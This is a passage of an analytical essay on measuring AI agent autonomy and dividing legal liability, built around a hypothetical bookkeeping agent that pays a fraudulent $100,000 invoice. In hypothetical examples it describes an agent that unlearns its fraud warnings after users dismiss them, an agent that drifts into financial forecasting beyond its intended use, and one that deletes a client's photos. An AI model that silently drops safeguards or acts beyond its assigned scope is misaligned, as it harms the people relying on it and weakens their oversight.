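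| Calculation | What it needs | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| ResQu share | A long record of proposals and approvals, from a period when the agent and the user behaved consistently | The firm, or the developer if it hosts the agent |
| Share of information and reasonableness | What the user saw, how often fraud looks like that, and the cost of each kind of mistake | The firm for the screen and the costs; possibly nobody for the frequency |
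| Degree of responsibility or Shapley value | Which precautions would have stopped this payment, separately and together | The developer for the agent; the firm for its own procedures |
| Shapley value with probabilities | How often each precaution fails, and whether they fail on the same invoices | The developer's test results and the firm's and the bank's fraud records |

The user has almost none of this evidence, and the two companies that have most of it are defendants. A court can only order them to hand over records they kept.

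Calculating the ResQu share also requires stable behavior. Douer and Meyer advise limiting the calculation to periods without learning, fatigue or other changes, and where that isn't possible, testing how much the result depends on the assumptions. An office agent may get a new model every few months, and each update would require a new record of its behavior.

Fraud is rare, which makes failure rates hard to estimate. Suppose the firm's records contain five earlier fake invoices in which a familiar supplier's bank details had changed, and the user caught three. With so few cases, a 95 percent confidence interval for the user's catch rate runs from about 15 to 95 percent. The firm could have learned far more by occasionally adding harmless test invoices to the queue.

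The agent is easier to test than the user. If the developer has kept the same version of the model, an expert can give it the same invoice a thousand times, with and without a particular safeguard, and count how often it proposes payment. Nobody can rerun what the user did that afternoon in the same way. The evidence about the agent could therefore be quite precise while the evidence about the user still rested on testimony, and a formula that combined them would be no more reliable than that testimony.

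More data would not settle which causal model to use. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a simple model that leaves out whose rock hit first, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In a more detailed model, Billy's degree is 0, and Suzy's is 1 or 1/2 depending on whether the model allows for Billy's accurate throw missing.

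Experts in the invoice case could disagree in the same way, even if they agreed on everything that happened. The developer's expert might treat the firm's missing phone list and the user's failure to call as two separate faults, while the firm's expert might treat them as a single failure to make a phone check. The developer's Shapley value is 2/3 under the first description and 1/2 under the second, a difference of about $16,700.

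## The view that autonomy is several quantities that cannot be added up

Levels, scores and causal shares all lead to disputes about how to describe the facts, and better evidence would settle only some of them. Roboticists and human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, partly explain these disputes by arguing that "autonomy" is one word for several properties. A machine can have a lot of one and little of another, and no fact about the machine determines how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

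### From one scale to four functions

The best-known early scale comes from work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of control. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

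The office agent is at level 5 because it pays once the user clicks "approve", but that level describes only the decision to pay. The agent also read the invoice, compared it with the supplier's record and wrote the one-line summary, and nobody checked any of that work.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four functions and proposed that designers choose a level of automation for each.

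| Function | In the invoice case | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reading the invoice and the supplier's record | Agent |
| Analyzing information | Judging whether anything looks wrong | Agent |
| Choosing an action | Deciding to pay | Agent proposes, user approves |
| Carrying out the action | Sending the transfer | Agent, after approval |

The user decided whether to pay, but had to rely on information the agent had selected. The firm could have reversed these roles, with the user reading every invoice and the agent deciding whether to pay. Neither arrangement is simply more autonomous than the other.

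Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers, who can ask how automating each function would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skill, and what the consequences of a mistake would be. Designers can do this without combining the four levels into one.

### What became of ALFUS's combined score

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes the most thorough attempt to measure robots' autonomy. Specialists from the US military, civilian agencies and contractors developed the framework over 17 workshops. It rates a machine on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from humans. Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to show why one axis is not enough. It runs a whole cycle without help, but nobody considers it highly autonomous.

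Each axis has its own metrics. One proposed metric for environmental complexity is the number of moves a robot could make divided by the number that would be correct. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every move is correct, so the ratio is 1, and it rises as correct moves become rarer. Metrics for human independence include the fraction of the mission that people spend intervening, how much of the plan they wrote, and their workload.

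Even the metrics on one axis can conflict. Suppose the office agent works through an eight-hour day and the user spends four seconds approving each of 300 payments. That comes to 20 minutes, or about 4 percent of the day. Huang and colleagues associate levels 7 to 9 with human interaction of 6 to 35 percent of the time, so by this metric the agent is above level 9. But they put machines whose decisions a human approves at levels 4 to 6, which would include this agent.

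Combining the axes was harder still. The group considered averaging the three scores into a single index but generally agreed that this would oversimplify, and they grayed out the single number in a diagram of the framework. They asked, but did not settle, whether a designer could treat scores of 5, 5 and 5 as equivalent to 2, 5 and 8, or to 7, 2 and 6, since each set adds up to 15.

An appendix tries out a simpler version, which assumes that every step on every axis counts equally. Each axis gets a score from 0 to 3, and the sum is the machine's level. Very different machines could then reach level 6:

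| Machine | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled, on a hard mission in difficult surroundings | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Largely independent, on a hard mission in the simplest surroundings | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| In the middle on all three axes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

If one of these machines injured someone, a court that knew only its level could not tell whether a person had been steering it.

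The group could have given more important metrics greater weight, but it had no guidelines for choosing the weights. For the time being, it allowed a weight of one for a relevant metric and zero for an irrelevant one. An illustration of its planned software nevertheless uses weights of 1 and 1.2 for a subtask with scores of 6 and 8, which gives a combined score of (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2, or 7.8. With the same weights, a subtask with two perfect scores of 10 would get 11.

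The group also changed what it meant by "level of autonomy". At the first workshop, the term covered all three axes. By 2007 it referred only to human independence, and the group called the three axes together "contextual autonomous capability".

The group became a committee of SAE International in January 2008, according to a project history from NIST, the US standards institute that sponsored the work. The vocabulary has lasted better than the combined score. *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2025) is an SAE recommended practice. SAE reaffirmed it in 2019 and "stabilized" it in June 2025, which means SAE no longer reviews it regularly.

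RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a page on a robotics teaching site, notes ALFUS has drawbacks that "prevent its direct implementation". It also describes a later method that predicts a machine's potential for autonomy from tests done before use. Such a prediction might help a buyer, but a court has to assess what the machine did on a particular day.

### Whether to abandon levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (Defense Science Board, 2012) recommended that the US Defense Department abandon levels of autonomy and the debate over how to define them, although the military had already paid for many studies of them. It found that levels led designers to focus on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together, and gave the false impression that a vehicle could operate at one level for an entire mission. In practice a system can be at several levels at once, as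 when a drone follows its route unaided while a person decides where to point its camera.

The task force proposed that designers ask which people in the chain of command share each mental task with the computer, how that division changes during a mission, and what the design gives up for what it gains. For example, a system tuned to give precise results in familiar situations may become brittle in unfamiliar ones. The Defense Science Board warned that when designers make such trade-offs without noticing, they can cause failures that people attribute to "human error".

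This is useful in the invoice case. If the developer made the agent quick with familiar suppliers and that made it worse at noticing changed bank details, the user's mistake was partly a result of the developer's choice, which a single level of autonomy would not show.

Three years later, the department's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeated the recommendation to adopt the three-part framework. But the task force was judging whether levels help people design military systems, so its findings don't rule out a regulator using a level as a threshold for a legal duty.

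Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) made a more precise objection in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They separated self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, cite the distinction as evidence that autonomy has several facets.

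The office agent is highly self-directed but not very self-sufficient when it runs on the older model with approval switched off. The reverse is true when it runs on the newer model and must wait for approval. Adding scores for the two properties could give both versions the same total, although the first is far more dangerous.

Subtracting an agent's capability from the freedom it is given would be more informative than adding the two, because the danger comes from giving an agent more freedom than it can handle. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that the risk of a robot's mission rises with the gap between the capability the mission requires and the capability the robot has. The gap also suggests that a person bears some responsibility, since somebody decided to give the agent that much freedom.

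In a 2018 exchange in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, human factors researchers debated whether to keep levels of automation. David Kaber opened by critiquing the assumptions behind models of types and levels of automation. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning suggested that the field consider giving up levels as a guide to design, because there was little evidence that they predict how people perform in complex workplaces. Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-function model, defended stages and levels. In 2014, he and others had combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but left people worse at coping when the automation failed.

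That finding is a good reason to keep levels in research. It could also help show that a firm should have expected its approver to miss errors. But an average across experiments doesn't show what the approver, the firm or the developer contributed to one stolen payment, so courts would gain little even if Wickens is right.

In *Coming to Terms*, a column in an aviation magazine, Newman (2020) rejects levels for a different reason, arguing that a person or system performs a task either autonomously or under supervision, with nothing in between. On this view, the office agent prepares payments autonomously and sends them under supervision. A court could apply that test easily, but it would have to treat a user who has four seconds per payment the same as one who phones every supplier.

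### Profiles for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the idea of separate dimensions to AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They grade a system from 0 to 5 on autonomy and three other properties. Efficacy is its ability to perceive and affect its environment, goal complexity is how complicated a goal it can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They publish the grades as a profile and don't add them up. The last column of this table shows the result of adding them.

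| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

ChatGPT-3.5 has a higher sum than AlphaGo but a lower grade for autonomy. AlphaGo and Claude have the same grade for autonomy, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a simulated board and Claude can operate a computer. Replacing the profile with the sum would hide both facts.

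The grade for efficacy already combines two scales, the size of an agent's impact and the kind of environment it acts in. An agent gets a 3 if it has comprehensive control of a simulated world, intermediate impact through human intermediaries, or minor impact on physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the relative weights of the three environments may need to change for particular uses.

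The dimensions also overlap. While the user has to approve each payment, the office agent affects the world only through a human intermediary, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a mediated environment. If the firm switches off approval, the agent's autonomy rises. Its efficacy probably rises too, because its environment is no longer mediated, although the increase is hard to judge because an electronic transfer isn't a physical object. Adding the grades would count one decision by the firm twice.

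An agent's profile changes when a developer gives it new tools or memory, or when a company deploys it somewhere else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore favor reassessing each deployment regularly, and they ask at what point a modified agent becomes a different one. They also note that nobody has yet validated metrics for the four dimensions.

### Autonomy that changes during the work

Even a profile of a single deployment could be out of date within hours. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an agent's autonomy is stochastic, dynamic and fluid. It is stochastic because the same request can lead to different steps. It is dynamic because the agent's output affects what the user asks for next, and the user's reactions affect how much initiative the agent then takes. It is fluid because the agent learned its behavior instead of following explicit rules, so how much it decides for itself varies with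 the context.

Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a research agent whose user keeps preferring peer-reviewed articles to preprints. The agent starts to favor peer-reviewed articles without being told to. When it later leaves out a preprint, the choice comes partly from the agent and partly from the user's habits. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that it will often be impossible to separate the human's contribution from the machine's, a problem they call "unmappability". They argue that the law may have to treat the two as equivalent for purely practical reasons.

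They say current liability law relies on two kinds of control: the user's control over the output, and the developer's ability to foresee how people will use the system. Both become unclear when an agent adapts. In their example, an agent built to draft contracts gradually takes on financial forecasting and makes a serious error. The developer argues that forecasting was never its intended use, and the user replies that the agent had shown it could do the work.

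Something similar could have happened at the bookkeeping firm. Suppose the agent used to warn the user about every change of bank details. The user dismissed 40 warnings in a row because the changes were genuine, and the agent learned to stop giving them. When the fraudulent invoice arrived, the agent stayed silent because of the developer's training method, the firm's decision to let it learn on the job, and the user's 40 dismissals. A score for the agent's autonomy that afternoon would not separate these causes.

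But a court might not need to separate them completely. Mukherjee and Chang develop their argument mainly for copyright and patents, where the legal question is who originated an idea. In a negligence case, the court asks whether each party took reasonable care. The 40 dismissed warnings would be in the log, and an expert could find out whether the developer had allowed the agent to unlearn a fraud check. Mukherjee and Chang support their claims with hypothetical examples, so it is unclear how often real agents change this much. Their argument is a strong objection to giving an agent one fixed score, but it doesn't show that the records of its behavior are useless.

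### How a different weight reverses a ranking

The difficulty of adding up different properties also appears in the grades that Cihon and colleagues gave ten applications after inspecting their code. They didn't add the grades, but if lower, middle and higher count as 1, 2 and 3, two of the applications compare as follows.

| Attribute | Composio | GPT-Academic |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3 | 3 |
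| Environment | 3 | 3 |
| Orchestration | 1 | 3 |
| Human in the loop | 3 | 1 |
| Observability | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |
| Total with human in the loop counted twice | 14 | 13 |

GPT-Academic is more autonomous than Composio if every attribute has a weight of 1, but the order reverses once the weight for human in the loop passes 1.5. Nothing in the code determines whether that weight should be 1 or 2.

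A regulator who used the equal weights might impose extra duties on any application with a total of 12 or more. The rule would cover GPT-Academic, which is configured to request human input at every step, but exempt Composio, which is configured never to request it.

Pairs like this are common. Ten applications make 45 pairs, and in 25 of them each application has a higher grade than the other on at least one attribute, so either can rank higher, depending on the weights. In 18 pairs, one application has a higher grade on at least one attribute and a lower grade on none, so it ranks at least as high whatever the weights. The applications in the other two pairs have identical grades.

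The attributes interact, so better weights would not solve the whole problem. Suppose an agent has no tools and can only talk. Taking it out of its container could raise its environment grade from 1 to 3 and its total by two points, even though it could still only talk. For an agent that can run code, the same two points could mean access to every file on the machine. Cihon and colleagues recognize that impact depends on how actions and environment combine, but leave such dependencies to future work.

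### Composite scores in medicine and law

Supporters of a single score can reply that other professions add unlike things together all the time. Doctors rate a newborn from 0 to 2 on heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and color, and the sum is the Apgar score. Many American states pay injured workers partly according to a percentage of impairment. The American Medical Association's guides, which many of those states use, combine two impairments A and B with the formula

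A + B × (1 − A).

A worker with impairments of 50 and 20 percent therefore has a combined impairment of 60 percent. If compensation can depend on a formula that combines a back injury with a hand injury, it may seem odd to object to an autonomy formula that combines orchestration with observability.

These scores work because people can check them against outcomes, as doctors do when they compare Apgar scores with what later happens to the babies. Researchers don't yet have an outcome against which to check an autonomy score. They could choose the weights that best predict financial losses, and insurers would probably welcome the result. But that score would measure risk, and a firm's carelessness could raise it without changing the agent's autonomy.

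The impairment formula is justified differently, because both of its inputs are already percentages of the same thing and the states that use it adopted it before the worker got hurt. A legislature could also adopt weights for autonomy in advance, so that companies would at least know the rule. The reply therefore works for a regulator who needs a threshold and will defend the weights as policy, but not for an expert witness who chooses the weights after the loss.

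### When a profile is enough

Another reply is to accept that the dimensions don't add up and use the profile of separate ratings. A regulator can write a rule with several conditions, such as requiring a person's approval for any payment that is above $10,000, goes to a new account and can't be reversed. Nobody has to decide how many points irreversibility is worth. The rule would have covered the stolen $100,000, and it would not apply to an agent that only drafts letters, however independently that agent works.

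For regulation, this answers most of the objection, but it gives raters more to disagree about. If two raters agree 80 percent of the time on each of four dimensions, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on the whole profile only about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). A rule that uses only one or two dimensions avoids much of this disagreement.

Profiles are much less useful for apportionment, because four numbers about the agent are no better than one for dividing the damages. The jury might learn from the grades how dangerous the agent was, which bears on how much care each party owed.

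### Control over the harmful act

The most promising reply is that liability may require measuring only one dimension of autonomy. The loss came from a single transfer, so a court can ask how much control a person had over that transfer and ignore the agent's generality and the complexity of its goals. The ALFUS group did something similar when it limited "level of autonomy" to human independence and treated the mission and the environment as context.

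Narrowing the question to one act removes many of the conflicts. The court doesn't have to compare a payment agent with a coding agent, or average supervised work in the morning with unsupervised work at night. It also doesn't matter that the agent was at several levels of autonomy at once, as long as the evidence shows what happened when the money was transferred.

Control still has several parts. To stop the payment, the user needed the authority to reject it, information that would reveal the fraud, and enough time to use that information. The user had full authority but could not see the changed bank details and had only four seconds. Averaging the three would suggest moderate control, even though the user had almost no chance of catching the fraud.

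Huang and colleagues noticed the same problem with robots. A robot with poor perception can't carry out an ambitious plan, however good its tactics are, so they suggested using the lower of the two scores instead of the average. Applied to the user, that rule sensibly implies that control over the payment was no better than the information on the screen. But the rule only sets an upper limit on the user's control and doesn't give a percentage.

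It also directs attention to whoever set that ceiling. The developer wrote the summary that left out the bank details, and the firm gave one employee 300 payments a day. A jury can weigh those two decisions without knowing how autonomous the agent was.

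## The view that responsibility should be assigned without measuring autonomy

If a jury can judge the developer's summary and the firm's workload directly, a legislature may not need a measure of autonomy either. It could decide in advance who has which duties and who pays for any harm. The US military has regulated autonomous weapons in roughly this way since 2012, and some newer proposals and laws take a similar approach to AI systems in general.

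### How the Pentagon sorts weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| Class | What the weapon does once activated | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
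| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can step in and stop it | Not for certain defensive uses against equipment, such as intercepting missiles aimed at a base |
| Autonomous without such supervision | Selects and engages targets itself | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, and determine when to fire, all by itself. A homing missile that locks on after launch can also count as semi-autonomous, as long as the crew's procedures make it likely that the missile's seeker will find only the targets the crew chose. A weapon that searches for any tank of a particular model does not count, because a type of target is not a specific group of targets.

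The senior review takes place before formal development and again before the weapon enters service, and three officials must approve each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask the operator for more input. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

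A weapon that officials have approved needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose for AI agents would lapse for similar reasons.

The department also gives duties to people who take no part in its reviews. The military services must certify that operators have the right training, and must give them controls that show clearly which actions are the operator's and which the machine's. Commanders must use each weapon as the department approved. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates one must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. If an attack goes wrong, an investigator can therefore ask whether each of these people met their duties, without first deciding how autonomous the weapon was.

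All these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the department does not define. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The phrase is often mistaken for a requirement to keep a human in the loop. The policy contained no such requirement and did not ban autonomous weapons, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

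There is little public evidence of how well the scheme works. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has since disclosed little about how it applies the policy to particular weapons. The policy is also internal, so it determines who answers to whom within the military but not who compensates a victim.

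### A category can be disputed too

Sorting by function avoids having to add up unlike things, but somebody still has to decide which category a weapon belongs in. Just Security describes the Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack, which would make it semi-autonomous. The drone could be in either class, depending on the rules its users follow.

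A target group can also change after someone approves it. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones' attacks broke the law of war.

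The bookkeeping firm could face a similar dispute. Suppose the user approves "this month's invoices from our 12 regular suppliers" as a batch, and one invoice has new bank details. The firm could argue that the user approved paying that supplier, and the user could reply that the approval covered only the account on file. A better measure of autonomy would not resolve this dispute, but drafting the rule more carefully would. If the rule defined a payee by account number instead of by name, the new account would need separate approval.

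The categories may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, because software now links many separate machines. General-purpose agents raise the same issue when one agent finds the invoices, another checks them, and a third sends the money.

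The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts the American phrase for the human's role with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's requirement of "clear human responsibility". Countries have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, and an expert group began meeting in 2016. In 2023, the UN announced that it wanted a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reports that countries have made only modest progress, partly because they disagree about what such a weapon is.

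How autonomy is defined can also affect companies. In early 2026, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Such a safeguard depends on which weapons count as fully autonomous, even if nobody scores their autonomy.

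### Who could have prevented the harm, and who can pay

Kolt proposes assigning liability for harm caused by AI agents according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it, without classifying the agents first. The rule follows from Kolt's view that liability exists to compensate victims and to encourage caution in the people who build and run agents.

Kolt rejects culpability as the main criterion because everyone involved could point to the AI agent's autonomy as an excuse. Ordinary agency law could make this worse, because an employer's liability for a worker depends largely on how much the employer controls the worker. A company that left its AI agent alone might therefore owe less than one that supervised it. Asking what the company could have done avoids this problem, since a company that could have supervised its agent could have prevented the harm,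 even if it didn't supervise it.

A court would assess ability from a party's access to information about the agent, such as safety test results, and from its power to change the agent's design or operation. It would also consider the party's technical and financial resources. In the invoice case, the evidence might look like this:

| Party | What it could know | What it could change | Ability to pay |
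|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the agent misses fake invoices | The fraud checks and the one-line summary | Probably good, unless it is a small startup |
| Firm | How many payments one employee approves, and how fast | The workload, the approval rules and the phone checks | Fair, and better with insurance |
| User | What the summary shows | The decision on each payment | Poor |

The criterion protects the user, who had the least information and the least money. A liability scale based on levels of autonomy could make the user bear half the loss or more, because the user was the last person to approve the payment.

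Kolt then uses agency law to decide when liability should arise. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal is liable for harm that an agent causes within its actual authority, and for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under this rule, the bookkeeping firm could be liable for giving one employee 300 payments a day to approve, even if the agent worked as the developer had promised.

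Agency law limits this liability to foreseeable harm. Kolt is unsure whether to keep the limit for AI agents, because their behavior is hard to predict and outsiders can see little of it. The limit would probably make no difference for the office agent, because fake invoices with new bank details are a common fraud that anyone who builds or buys a payment agent should expect.

The standard of care could also vary with the product. Human agents with special skills must use them, so by analogy an AI agent built for bookkeeping would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Kolt warns that this might lead well-resourced developers to avoid making specialized agents. The rule would also be awkward to apply to the office agent if its developer had sold it as a general assistant and the firm had used it to process payments.

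Much of the evidence would have to come from the agent's own records. Kolt supports proposals to log what agents do, attach identifiers that show when an agent took part in an activity, and give outside auditors more access to the underlying models. These records would be just as useful for calculating an autonomy score, but under Kolt's criterion a court could use them directly.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

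Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have proposed a "canine agentic framework" based on medieval English law about animals. It sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organization can be held accountable for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
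|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot for businesses, which gave wrong legal advice | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritize emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents, with no meaningful human oversight |

The framework compares a low-risk AI system that has an owner to a Pomeranian. The owner must fix its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. A high-risk system that has an owner is like a pit bull. It needs closer regulation, and its owner can be liable for much more serious harm. Low-risk systems that nobody owns are like foxes, which medieval communities put up with. The framework largely tolerates these systems too, although someone who deliberately releases a malicious model or is extremely careless could still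 be liable. High-risk systems that nobody owns are like wolves, which medieval communities killed.

Regulators could place many systems in this table without examining their code. New York City's chatbot told business owners that they could serve cheese a rat had nibbled. The city ran the chatbot, so it is responsible for the chatbot's answers, however the model arrived at them.

The office agent has a deployer and a developer, so it is more like a dog with an owner than a wild fox or wolf. It is probably comparable to a pit bull if it can move $100,000 in one transfer, and closer to a Pomeranian if the firm limits it to paying phone bills. This distinction helps a regulator decide how closely to supervise payment agents, but it is less useful to the client's lawyer, who already knows whom to sue.

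The distinction between owned and unowned systems is also less clear in a lawsuit than in the table. An open-source model may have thousands of versions that no single organization maintains, but the copy that loses someone's money usually runs on somebody's account. If the bookkeeping firm had built its payment agent from such a model, the agent would count as the firm's even though the model would count as unowned.

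### What the law already does

California's section 1714.46, which began as Assembly Bill 316, stops all three defendants in the invoice case from blaming the agent's autonomy but leaves their other defenses available. The developer could not argue "the agent decided to pay, so we aren't responsible", but it could argue that the firm's workload made approval meaningless. An argument that nobody could have foreseen the agent's decision may be harder to classify, because it is formally about foreseeability but depends on how independently the agent behaved. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so this argument would be weak for invoice fraud and stronger if an agent did something very strange.

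California defines artificial intelligence partly as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The European Union's AI Act similarly covers systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Neither law provides a scale or method for measuring a system's level. Under the AI Act, autonomy helps determine whether something counts as an AI system, but the heaviest duties depend mostly on the system's use, such as hiring or credit scoring. An agent that screens job applicants under close supervision may therefore be subject to more duties than one that pays invoices without supervision.

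The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof that the manufacturer was careless. The directive contains no autonomy score, but a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. This ability would be relevant if the office agent had learned to stop warning users about changed bank details.

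The client in the invoice case could not use the directive, because it excludes purely financial loss. If the agent had instead permanently deleted a client's family photos while tidying a shared folder, the client could claim against the developer, because loss of personal data can qualify for compensation. The client would have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court would presume the defect if the developer withheld relevant evidence it had been ordered to disclose. The bookkeeping firm would not be liable under the directive unless it had substantially modified the agent. If separate companies had made the model and the agent and both were liable, the client could recover the full amount from either.

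Courts have also refused to let companies disown what their AI systems tell the public. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. In an earlier Canadian case, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline lost and was held responsible for the chatbot's promise of a discount, just as it would have been for a promise on its website.

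Schneier concludes that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, and that the law should hold that person or organization responsible as it would if the agent were human. He cites the shopping agents that Visa and OpenAI are building together, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility when its agent buys something the customer doesn't want.

On this view, the bookkeeping firm would have to answer to its client for the stolen $100,000, just as it would if a human clerk had fallen for the fake invoice. This rule is simple and attractive for the client. But the Google and Air Canada cases were easier because neither court had to divide the loss among a developer, a deployer and a user. Google both built and published its summaries, and Air Canada's customer had a claim only against the airline.

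Google's argument that people could check for themselves is also stronger in the invoice case. People who search the web owe Google no duty to verify its answers, whereas the firm paid the user to check payments. A court that rejected the argument against the public could still accept part of it against a trained employee who had the bank details in front of them. The argument would be much less convincing against a user who saw only a one-line summary.

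### The invoice case under each rule

The next table applies these rules to the original case, in which the user approved the payment after seeing a summary that left out the new bank details. The weapons rules apply only by analogy, with the supplier's account in place of a target.

| Rule | Who is responsible for the $100,000 | What is still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Duties modeled on Directive 3000.09 | The developer for unclear information, the firm for poor procedures, and the user for any lack of care | How to divide the loss if more than one of them failed |
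| Kolt's criterion | Mainly the developer and the firm | The share each company pays |
| Berkman Klein framework | The accountable owner of a fairly high-risk system | Whether that is the developer, the firm or both |
| California law | Anyone whose ordinary fault contributed to the loss | The percentages of fault |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody under this directive, because the loss is purely financial | Any claim under national law |
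| Deployer answers for its agent | The firm | How much the firm can recover from the developer |

None of these rules would let the developer escape responsibility by proving that its agent was highly autonomous. Most would also be easier for the client to use than a rule based on autonomy levels, because the client could name a defendant without an expert's rating of the agent. But under several of them, the court would still have to decide the percentages of responsibility that it wanted a measure of autonomy to supply.

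### Ability to prevent harm is also a quantity

A supporter of measurement can object that Kolt's criterion also requires it, because "ability to prevent harm" comes in degrees and a court would have to estimate it before comparing the developer with the firm.

Suppose again that the developer's fraud filter would have stopped 80 of every 100 fake invoices, and the firm's phone check 40. If the two precautions fail independently, adding the phone check to the filter stops only 8 more invoices, while adding the filter to the phone check stops 48 more. Treating the developer as twice as able to prevent the loss, and making it pay two-thirds, seems natural but doesn't account for this overlap.

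Someone has to decide which of these figures counts as each party's ability. Averaging each party's two figures gives 64 and 24, the same Shapley values that Mu and Najib's method produces. Kolt's criterion avoids measuring the agent's autonomy, but a court that used it to set percentages would again have to determine causal shares, with all the evidence that requires.

The criterion also combines the ability to prevent harm with the ability to pay, which have no common unit. Suppose the developer is a startup with excellent control over the agent but only $30,000 in the bank, while the firm has little control but a large insurance policy. A court's answer would depend on how much weight it gave each ability, and the criterion provides no basis for choosing the weights.

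Kolt's supporters can answer that the criterion works better for choosing defendants than as a formula. A legislature could use it to make developers and deployers liable, but not ordinary employees. It could then require both developers and deployers to carry insurance, much as the UK government must aim to ensure that the company behind a self-driving car is in good financial standing. That would take wealth out of the calculation, but it wouldn't settle how the two insurers divide the damages.

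### Several defendants who can all pay

Joint and several liability would let the client collect in full, but the two companies would still have to divide the damages between themselves. If both are solvent, that division could be the main dispute in the case.

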